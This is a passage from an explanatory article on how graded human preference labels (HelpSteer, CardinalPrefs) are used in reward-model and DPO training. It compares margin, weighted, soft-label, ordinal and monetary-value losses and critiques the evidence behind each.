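For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and a reader could reasonably prefer either.

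Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and unclear requests influenced over 75% of disagreements. The percentages are approximate, because when three of the researchers labelled the same 50 HelpSteer2 pairs, their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of only 0.58. A disagreement about length can also involve an error that one annotator missed. Still, the results make it unlikely that the filter removes mainly mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can reflect subjective preferences, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

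Length was the most common cause of these disagreements, and NVIDIA's guidelines also settle some of them in advance by instructing annotators to mark down unnecessary length and choose the shorter answer in a tie. This should make grades more repeatable, but it replaces some annotators' tastes with the company's.

A reward model trained on combined ratings does not reliably identify contested pairs. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they had significant preferences in both directions. The size of this gap identified contested pairs no better than guessing. A model that predicted how often annotators would give each rating did better, ranking a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

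### Testing votes that had passed the filter

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether stronger grades predict greater agreement in HelpSteer3. They held out each vote on a pair in turn. When the other votes favoured the same answer, they averaged the strength of those votes and recorded whether the held-out vote favoured that answer too.

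| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The lowest and highest groups differed by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.98 to 4.32. Khorasani and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't show that the grades are calibrated probabilities or evenly spaced. They also note that the figures apply only when the other annotators agree.

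The larger problem is that NVIDIA had already filtered these votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the same rule as before, which keeps the three closest votes and drops the pair if they span more than 2 points. The public dataset contains the filtered votes, since NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page lists individual preferences from at most three annotators, although up to five graded each pair.

NVIDIA's filter makes the two 100% figures inevitable. If the other two votes average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. A vote for the opposite answer would be −1 or lower, at least 3 points from that 2 or 3, so NVIDIA would have dropped the opposing vote or the whole pair.

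Even random votes would produce this pattern. If three annotators each rolled a die to choose one of the six grades, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would pass the spread rule. The same test on those 60 would give 90% agreement in the lowest group and 100% in the other two. The audit therefore provides no evidence that "much better" replicates more reliably than "slightly better". Meta's finding that annotators agreed more often on clearer differences supports that idea better.

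In the lowest group, 118 of the 3,236 votes (3.65%) were dissenting. A dissenting vote can pass the filter only when all three votes are slight preferences. The average strength in this group was 1.229, which implies that for about 1,750 of the 3,236 votes, the other two votes were both "slightly better". The third annotator favoured the opposite answer in about 7% of those cases.

Random votes that passed the spread rule would disagree 25% of the time in those cases. If the first two votes are both +1, the third can only be −1, 1, 2 or 3, and one of those four favours the other answer. The direction of a slight preference therefore replicates much better than chance in the filtered data. The disagreement rate was probably higher than 7% in the original votes, because the filter removed stronger opposing votes.

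Comparing the reliability of the grades would require the votes that NVIDIA discarded. Zhang and colleagues have released HelpSteer2's individual annotations from before filtering, so researchers could repeat the test on those annotations, using differences between ratings instead of grades.

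## Training methods compared on the same graded labels

A developer has to decide how the training loss should use a grade such as "much better", even if every annotator means the same thing by it. The grade can set the distance between two scores, the weight of a comparison, a probability or an interval. Researchers have been able to try all four on the same labels because NVIDIA published HelpSteer's grades.

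### Four uses for one grade

In these formulas, d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and σ turns a gap into a probability, as in Llama 2's margin loss.

| Method | What the grade sets | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Nothing | −log σ(d) |
| Margin loss | A distance, m | −log σ(d − m) |
| Scaled loss | A weight, w | −w log σ(d) |
| Soft label | A probability, p | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) |
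| Ordinal regression | An interval, from s to t | −log [σ(t − d) − σ(s − d)] |

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss alongside HelpSteer2-Preference, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A "much better" vote affects training as if the dataset contained it three times. The weight matters when votes conflict, or when the reward model can fit one pair only by fitting another less well, but it doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be.

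A soft label does set a target for the gap d, because the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p / (1 − p)). Apple's researchers turned grades into soft labels when training the language models behind Apple Intelligence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives these example values for a four-grade scale like Llama 2's.

| Grade | Soft label | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
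| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Soft labels are easier to check than margins or weights, because a label of 0.95 is a prediction that 95% of annotators would choose the same answer. Vote counts can't show that a margin or weight of 3 is too high, because it doesn't correspond to a share of annotators. If annotators agree with each other about as often as Meta's helpfulness model agreed with them, labels of 0.95 and 0.65 are too confident, and the reward gaps should be about 1.4 and 0.2.

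The losses also suit different meanings of "much better". A soft label fits when annotators mean that they are confident, and a margin fits when they mean that the difference is large. A weight comes closest to importance, since it determines how heavily training penalizes a mistake on that comparison. If an annotator grades an obvious spelling correction "much better" because they are certain of it, the grade is reasonable as a soft label but misleading as a margin, because the improvement is small.

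### Three slight votes against one strong vote

The choice of loss matters most when votes conflict. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and a fourth finds B much better. The margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95.

| Loss | Best gap in A's favour |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.10 |
| Margin loss | 1.71 |
| Scaled loss | 0 |
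| Soft label | 0.30 |

Under the scaled loss, the three slight votes have a total weight of 3, the same as the single strong vote, so they cancel. In general, the best gap is the log of the ratio of A's total weight to B's. With soft labels, each slight vote counts as a 75% chance that A wins and the strong vote as a 5% chance. The average is 57.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.30.

The margin loss has the opposite effect and widens A's lead, because the margins on the three votes for A push the scores further apart. A single vote's pull on the gap cannot exceed 1, and the vote for B would already be close to that limit with a margin of 1, so raising its margin to 3 adds very little. The strength of the fourth annotator's objection hardly counts, since the best gap would have been 1.78 if they had found B only slightly better.

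A developer who wants to predict the next annotator's vote needs a gap of 1.10, but one who treats the grades as amounts of benefit should prefer a gap of zero, because three people gain 1 each from A and one person loses 3.

NVIDIA's filter would hide this conflict, because the pair would enter the training data as "slightly better" for A, without any record of the fourth vote. Conflicts in HelpSteer's combined labels are therefore mostly between similar pairs, and the losses differ less than they would if developers trained on the original votes.

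### NVIDIA's comparison of three losses

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference's 6,766 training pairs and scored them on RewardBench. They started some from an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model and others from the same model after training it to predict the annotators' separate helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
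| Chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest score both times. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 before it was trained on any comparisons. Training it further with the plain loss lowered that score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss makes the best use of preference strength. But it may also have helped by giving less weight to the votes most likely to be wrong. In that case, the grades would be working as confidence ratings, and the scores would not have to reflect how much better one answer is. OpenAI's all-or-nothing test of low-confidence labels did not include reduced weights, such as 1 instead of 3.

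The advantage is also small. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so a score near 92 has a standard error of at least half a point. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which tends to inflate all the figures. Although the overall scores were equal at 91.5, the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%.

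### Learning where each grade begins

Margins, weights and soft labels all require a developer to choose a number for each grade. Ordinal regression instead learns the boundaries between grades from the data. These boundaries are similar to those between an observer's levels of confidence in signal detection theory. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies ordinal regression to reward models, assuming that an annotator perceives the true reward gap plus random noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result.

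The table shows how this works with invented boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero.

| Grade | Perceived gap | Chance if the true gap is 0 | Chance if the true gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 3 | 5% | 27% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 13% | 35% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% | 20% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 24% | 11% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 20% | 5% |
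| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 13% | 2% |
| B much better | Below −3 | 5% | 1% |

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the annotator's grade. For a single "A better" label, it is lowest at a gap of 2.25, the middle of that grade's interval. An "A much better" label has no upper boundary, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With these boundaries, the three slight votes for A and one strong vote for B would give a gap of 0.29, close to the soft-label result.

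Training adjusts the boundaries and the reward model together. A symmetric version gives A and B mirror-image boundaries, as in the table, while an asymmetric version learns the boundaries for each side separately. The researchers also tested an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for each boundary the reward gap is on the wrong side of, so mistaking "much better" for "slightly better" is penalized more than mistaking it for "better".

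When the boundaries are learned, training can lower the loss just by scaling up the scores and boundaries together. With a gap of 2.25, the chance of an "A better" label is 36%. Doubling the gap and all the boundaries raises it to 64%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.9%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if a model can place every training pair in its correct interval, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The researchers therefore add λ times the sum of the squared boundaries to the loss. The boundaries kept growing throughout training without this penalty but settled with it.

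The developer still has to choose λ, and its best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset. Ordinal regression replaces a hand-picked number for each grade with a single number that affects the size of all the reward gaps.

### Results that vary with the model

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compared the losses on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows RewardBench scores, with the symmetric version of ordinal regression in the last column.

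| Language model and dataset | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
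| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

Ordinal regression had the best average, but it came first in only three of the six settings. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it came first in four. Soft labels came first with Zephyr on HelpSteer2 and last with the other two models. No obvious property of the models explains why the order changes so much, and each score comes from a single training run.

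Another experiment in the paper suggests that scores vary by several points from run to run. The researchers corrupted HelpSteer2's labels by moving some one grade up or down at random, then trained the symmetric ordinal model on the result. It scored 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with 75% of the labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. Extra label errors are unlikely to have improved the model by 3.8 points, so much of that difference must be chance, and most of the differences between losses are no larger.

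The researchers present this experiment as evidence that ordinal regression tolerates noisy grades. It also shows that RewardBench scores depend little on those grades. Moving a label by one grade can turn "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but it never reverses the preference. A model trained on labels that were nearly all off by one grade picked the better answer as often as one trained on the original labels. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned preference strength.

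The main comparison also has no plain Bradley-Terry model, so it can't show whether any of these ways of using the grades was better than ignoring them. The researchers trained every model for eight passes through the data, but NVIDIA had found that Bradley-Terry models overfit HelpSteer2-Preference after one pass. Choosing the version with the best validation accuracy should have limited the effect of overfitting, but ordinal regression may have done better partly because long training harmed it less.

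### Predicted grades and the size of errors

An ordinal model can also predict the grade itself, which is a more direct test of whether it has learned about preference strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that on HelpSteer3's validation data, about 85% of predictions were within one grade of the label and 55% were exactly right. On HelpSteer2's test set, the figures were 72.5% and 29.7%.

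Even the lower figures should be compared with a baseline that always predicts a tie. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22% of labels are 0, and another 33% are −1 or +1. If the test set has the same mix, this baseline would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. The ordinal model does better, but it has learned less about strength than 72.5% might suggest.

The researchers tested whether a developer could get the same result by adding boundaries to a finished reward model. They fitted boundaries to models they had already trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. At best, these predicted 48.7% of labels to within one grade, and the researchers concluded that a model has to learn its scores and boundaries together. But always guessing a tie would probably have beaten all three models, which suggests a problem with the fitted boundaries. The researchers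 fitted them to the reward models' own training pairs, where a model separates the answers more reliably than on new pairs. The margin model's predictions were off by an average of 1.0 grades on those pairs and 2.2 on the test set. Fitting the boundaries on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

When the models misranked RewardBench pairs, the plain Bradley-Terry model scored the worse answer an average of 3.83 points higher than the better one, compared with 0.50 points for the ordinal model, a reduction of 87%. The researchers take this as a sign of better calibration.

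However, scores from reward models trained with different losses don't share a unit, and the penalty on the boundaries keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its average error by about the same amount without changing any rankings. Checking whether the improvement is real would require comparing each model's errors with the typical size of its own gaps. The largest errors, about 20 points for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, give a rough idea of each model's scale. The average error was 19% of the largest for the plain model and 20% for the ordinal one, so by this crude measure there is no improvement.

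The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, and that result doesn't depend on the units. It is the better evidence for ordinal regression, although it comes from one language model and one dataset.

### Putting grades into DPO

DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's, so developers can use grades in the same ways. Wang and colleagues trained plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO on HelpSteer2-Preference. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Their results on two other benchmarks were also close. If the grades helped, the benefit was too small for these tests to detect.

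Two methods from 2024 incorporate preference strength into DPO. Afra Amini, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell proposed the first, ODPO (DPO with an offset). It subtracts an offset that depends on the difference in quality between the answers, which makes it a margin loss for DPO.

The second is MMPO, which *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) builds from soft labels. It sets the soft label to σ(γm), where m is the quality difference and γ is a constant. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is exactly γm. If m is 2 and γ is 1.1, for example, the soft label is 0.90 and the best gap is 2.2. Unlike an offset, which widens the gap without giving it a target, MMPO penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow.

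Kim and colleagues took their quality differences from two datasets, one in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10 and one in which Reddit users had voted replies up or down. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | With GPT-4's scores | With Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
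| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

To test whether softer labels help by themselves, they also tried lowering every label by the same amount, either 0.1 or 0.2. On the dataset with GPT-4's scores, both versions scored 7.12, worse than ordinary DPO. This suggests that MMPO's advantage came from varying the label from pair to pair. Meta's experiment with margins lacked a comparison of this kind. But GPT-4 provided both the quality scores and the benchmark ratings on that dataset, and the difference between 7.40 and 7.53 is small.

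Kim and colleagues also checked whether the reward gaps were the right size. On comparisons from existing preference datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, MMPO's expected calibration error was 0.097, compared with 0.198 for DPO. This is better evidence than a ranking benchmark score that using quality differences made the gaps more accurate. However, any softer labels might have reduced DPO's overconfidence, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's dataset contains annotators' graded labels.

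### A noise scale for each prompt

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that drops Bradley-Terry's assumption of equally noisy judgments on every prompt and adjusts the spread of the noise with a number q for each one. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ((d − m) / q)

where m is the HelpSteer grade, from 1 to 3, and q lies between 0.5 and 2. When the gap equals the margin, the gradient that widens the gap has size 1 / (2q). A pair whose prompt has a q of 0.5 then has four times as much influence as one whose prompt has a q of 2.

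Khorasani and colleagues also changed how d depends on length. In ordinary DPO, an answer's reward is summed over all its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Suppose training raises the log probability of every token by 0.2, and β is 0.05. A 100-token answer then gains 1 point and a 300-token answer gains 3. That 2-point gap equals the difference between the margins for "slightly better" and "much better". They therefore average the reward over each answer's tokens and multiply it by a constant that keeps the rewards at a similar size.

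Estimating q is difficult because, without margins, doubling both the reward gap and the spread of the noise leaves the chance of a win unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can separate the two only when a prompt has several comparisons whose margins can't all be differences between fixed scores, such as 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data meet this condition, and even then the proof assumes more information than votes provide.

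They therefore estimate q by pooling information across prompts. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model provides reward gaps for the group it did not train on. A small network learns to predict q from the prompt's content, assigning higher values where the gaps tend to fall short of the margins. Finally, they freeze this network and train the language model itself.

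A high q may mean annotators disagree about a prompt, but it may also mean the task is hard or the auxiliary models handle it badly. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim to have measured annotators' noise. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to predict how widely annotators' grades varied, and on new prompts its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual variation. NVIDIA had already filtered out the pairs with the widest splits, which left less variation to predict.

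In the main test, 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with each method answered 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. A Skywork reward model chose between each method's answer and ordinary DPO's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Uses grades | Wins against DPO | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPO | Yes | 45.75% | 42.4% to 49.2% |
| ODPO | Yes | 52.81% | 49.4% to 56.2% |
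| DPO with fixed margins | Yes | 54.75% | 51.4% to 58.2% |
| New method without its learned scale | Yes | 56.56% | 53.1% to 60.0% |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% | 55.6% to 62.4% |
| New method with its learned scale | Yes | 65.31% | 62.0% to 68.6% |

In this experiment, ODPO and DPO with fixed margins differ only in the size of the margin, which is 0.75 times the grade in ODPO and the full grade in DPO with fixed margins. The result for MMPO is weak evidence against it, because its soft labels were close to the label of 1 that ordinary DPO gives every preferred response. After tests on a smaller model, Khorasani and colleagues set γ to 2.2, the highest value they tried, which turns the three grades into soft labels of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999.

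SimPO, from Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, uses only which answer in each pair was preferred and ignores how strongly. Its reward is an answer's average log probability per token, without a comparison to the starting model, and it applies the same margin to every pair. It did better than every method that used grades except the full version of the new method. A developer could gain more by changing how DPO handles length than by collecting grades, but SimPO differs from DPO in several ways, so its handling of length may not explain the result.

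The learned scale added almost nine percentage points to the new method, far more than fixed margins added to DPO. When Khorasani and colleagues compared the versions with and without it directly, the learned scale won 57.69% of the time. But in the version that did not adjust for length, adding a scale to fixed margins raised the win rate only from 54.75% to 55.81%. (That version borrowed its scale from a smaller model, which may have made it less effective.)

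Very little of the 65.31% can be confidently attributed to preference strength. The method uses the grades twice, as margins and in calculating q, but no experiment keeps the learned scale while giving every pair the same margin. Even the modest gain from fixed margins might have come from adding a margin of any kind, as with Llama 2. The new method also requires training five auxiliary models first, so it uses more compute than the DPO model it beats.

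All the models in the table were trained with a single random seed, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not how much the results would vary between training runs. The judge is a Skywork reward model, so a win means that the model scored an answer higher, not that people preferred it.

The new method also led on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against GPT-4-Turbo's, with an adjustment for length. It won 21.6% of comparisons with its learned scale and 17.8% without it, while DPO won 16.4%. DPO with fixed margins won 15.7% and SimPO 15.3%, although both had scored higher than DPO with the Skywork judge.

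## Asking annotators what an improvement is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to say how much an improvement was worth in money. Amounts of money have no upper limit, and $5 is five times $1 whatever the prompt. HelpSteer's annotators had only three grades in each direction, and their data don't show whether one "much better" answer is worth three "slightly better" ones or thirty. Whitfill and Slocum published their results as CardinalPrefs, a dataset of about 25,000 judgements, and proved that votes alone can't always identify the best model.

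### Identical votes, opposite preferences

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a tax question and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers, Hana and Ivan, agree on both points but weigh the prompts differently.

| Developer | Gain from model 1's tax answer | Gain from model 2's poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 5 | 1 | Model 1 |
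| Ivan | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

Hana and Ivan would cast identical votes, so an algorithm that sees only votes must choose the same one of the two models for both of them. That model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more votes wouldn't help if Hana and Ivan also prefer the same answer in every other pair.

According to the theorem, no algorithm that uses only votes can select the preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often votes lead to the wrong model. It also assumes that every vote accurately reflects the developer's preference.

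Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as having a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking its work, and training as deciding which strategy to use for which queries. If there are far more queries than the model can tell apart, even error-free votes can leave it much less useful than the best model available. In the worst case, the best model is more useful by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. Votes can undervalue a strategy like checking one's work because it makes most answers slightly worse by lengthening them but prevents a few serious mistakes.

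### When noise helps

Random variation in votes can reveal the strength of a preference, which error-free votes do not show. If both developers' votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, Hana would choose the better tax answer 99% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time, and Ivan's percentages would be reversed. With enough repeated votes, an algorithm could tell the two developers apart.

This works only if the noise depends on how much each developer gains, and with an obvious spelling error it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues note that the algorithm must also know the exact relationship between noise and gain in advance. They prove that under some other plausible relationships the loss can still be large.

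Pooling votes from different people can also favor an answer that leaves them worse off on average. Suppose 80% of people gain 1 point from answer A and the other 20% lose 10. Under Bradley-Terry, A wins 58% of the votes, although people lose 1.2 points on average. A would win the same share if everyone gained 0.34 points. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that pooled votes can reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit only if the chance of a vote rises linearly with the reward gap. Bradley-Terry's curve flattens at both ends, so the size of a few people's large losses hardly affects the vote.

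They also describe a limit on how well any algorithm can do when each person makes only one comparison. The worst-case loss grows as people's choices become more consistent, because there is less noise from which to infer how strong their preferences are. Under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons can reveal how preferences vary across the population.

### Naming a price

CardinalPrefs takes its prompts and answers from Anthropic's public comparisons and Chatbot Arena. Annotators put the better answer on top, then typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The dataset also includes a variant in which they gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it.

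The five annotators were undergraduates and experienced freelancers. They estimated that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than voting alone. In one example from Whitfill and Slocum, an annotator valued a list of common data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In another, a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a chatty but accurate one.

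These values are plausible, but they don't show that annotators can price improvements consistently. Each comparison in the training data has a value from only one annotator. On a small set that several annotators judged, their "congruence" was about 67%, but the paper doesn't say whether this refers to the preferred answer or the amount. Annotators earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for accuracy, measured by congruence. If congruence means agreement among annotators, the bonuses rewarded guessing the typical answer.

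### A target for the reward gap

The training loss for one comparison is

(d − w)²

where d is the reward gap in favour of the better answer and w is its stated value. Identity preference optimization has the same form, but with a target of 1 for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum use this loss in a version of DPO that they call CDPO, for cardinal DPO.

A margin loss also uses a number for each pair, but it never penalises a gap for being too wide. The table compares the two losses when the value, or margin, is 1.

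| Reward gap | Margin loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9 |

Under squared error, a single judgement gives the gap a finite target. If several people value the same pair, the best gap is the average of their values, with values for the second answer counted as negative. In the earlier example of three slight votes for A and one strong vote for B, values of 1, 1, 1 and −3 give a gap of zero. Averaging also avoids the problem with pooled votes, provided that a dollar means the same to each annotator.

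The drawback of squared error is that it is sensitive to extreme values. Under a margin loss, the gradient from a single comparison with respect to the gap can't exceed 1 in size, but under squared error it is twice the gap's distance from the target. An annotator who types 50 instead of 5 can therefore have a large effect on training.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this approach always selects the preferred model if it has accurate values for every possible pair of answers. The proof also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator as the last.

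### Choosing between two models

In the test with two models that differed on only three prompts, training only set how to mix the models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the one the annotator preferred. CDPO succeeded 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In this setup, DPO in effect gives more weight to the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO gives more weight to the one with the larger total value.

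The two methods favoured different models in only 48 of the 401 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both methods counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

Votes were therefore usually enough, at least for these models. The experiment may somewhat overstate the benefit of asking for money amounts, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions and expanded this one after it gave promising results. They also didn't test whether ordinary grades would have done as well. Adding up "slightly better" and "much better" grades across three prompts might have identified many of the same models.

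### From simulated values to real ones

In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the values. CDPO used the exact difference between two answers' scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each method, then used the reward model to score its new answers. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000.

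Whitfill and Slocum conclude that collecting values would be worthwhile even if it meant having only a tenth as much data. But the values in their experiment had no errors and came from the same reward model that judged the results. The experiment shows that CDPO can use accurate distances well, but it doesn't show that annotators can provide them.

The third experiment used the annotators' own values. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the annotator's preferred answer on comparisons held out from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

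| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the annotator's stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory, since a method that follows stated values should give up small improvements to gain large ones. But both methods were close to guessing overall, so it's hard to tell whether either had learned much about the annotators' preferences. On differences in substance, both were right less than half the time. The paper doesn't give the number of held-out comparisons, but the two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so there may have been very few style comparisons.

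The results also depended heavily on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy was 65% and DPO's was 50%. At 0.25, both were 34%, well below chance. Such large swings suggest that the training or the test was unstable, though Whitfill and Slocum describe CDPO's advantage as robust because CDPO never did worse than DPO in these tests.

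Both methods scored low on Arena-Hard, at 3.8% and 5.9%. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so the difference is about 11 wins and could be due to chance. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the models' reward gaps with the stated values on held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 56% lower than DPO's, which they take as evidence that the values contain a meaningful signal. But CDPO is trained to minimise this error directly, while DPO's gaps are in log odds. Whitfill and Slocum gave the values the same spread as Bradley-Terry gaps for training, but this doesn't make the comparison fair. If DPO's gaps had the same spread as the values but no relation to them, a model that learned nothing and gave every pair a gap of zero would have half DPO's error. A fairer test would multiply DPO's gaps by whatever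 constant fits the values best before calculating the error.

### What the amounts mean

All of these experiments used hypothetical payments. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review of earlier studies to argue that hypothetical and real payments are usually similar, but in the Grand Canyon study the hypothetical average was more than eight times the real one. Exaggeration would be harmless if everybody inflated every value by the same factor, but it would matter if annotators exaggerated more on some prompts, for example by naming generous sums for medical advice because it sounds important.

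Economists can ask such questions with real money at stake by using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A person states the most they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys at that price. Otherwise, they keep their money. They risk overpaying if they bid more than the item is worth to them and missing a good deal if they bid less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used this procedure with real stakes. Participants, who all had the same budget, bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded.

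Selling a single answer is harder, because an annotator who has read both answers already has the better one and no longer needs to buy it. Annotators also judge answers to other people's questions, so the price they give may reflect a guess about what the answer is worth to someone else.

Access to a model is easier to sell, and two experiments from 2026 asked for bids of this kind, though neither carried out the sales. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models at once, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The highest bid and the highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time. Compared with the original model, people bid on average 43 cents more for one fine-tuned to their own past preferences and 33 cents more for one fine-tuned to everyone's. The ratings put the models in the same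 order and separated the two fine-tuned models slightly more clearly. Bids therefore had no obvious advantage over ratings for picking the better model, but the study didn't test whether bids are better at measuring trade-offs between prompts.

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four models and bid up to $15 for access to the model they chose. Bids averaged $6.70 with a standard deviation of $4.21, and were not significantly related to ratings of writing style. Much of the variation in bids may come from differences between people, such as how much money they have or how often they use AI. CardinalPrefs compares values from the same person, so this result doesn't contradict it.

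Because of these differences, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's values by that annotator's standard deviation. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so without this step richer annotators could have more influence on the model. But as with equal voting budgets, the correction also removes real differences in how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to serve a single developer's preferences, which this rescaling leaves unchanged, but their training data combine values from five people.

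As with ratings, the correction can also go wrong when annotators receive different comparisons. Someone who would pay $1 for each of nine improvements and $100 for a tenth has a standard deviation of about $30, so dividing by it turns each $1 improvement into about 0.03. A colleague with the same preferences who never saw the $100 case would have a much smaller standard deviation, so their $1 improvements would count many times more.

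### Sliders for robot behaviour

Robotics researchers had already tried a numerical format that didn't involve money. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two videos of a robot doing a task and had them set a slider between the videos. The middle meant no preference, and each end meant a strong preference for the video on that side.

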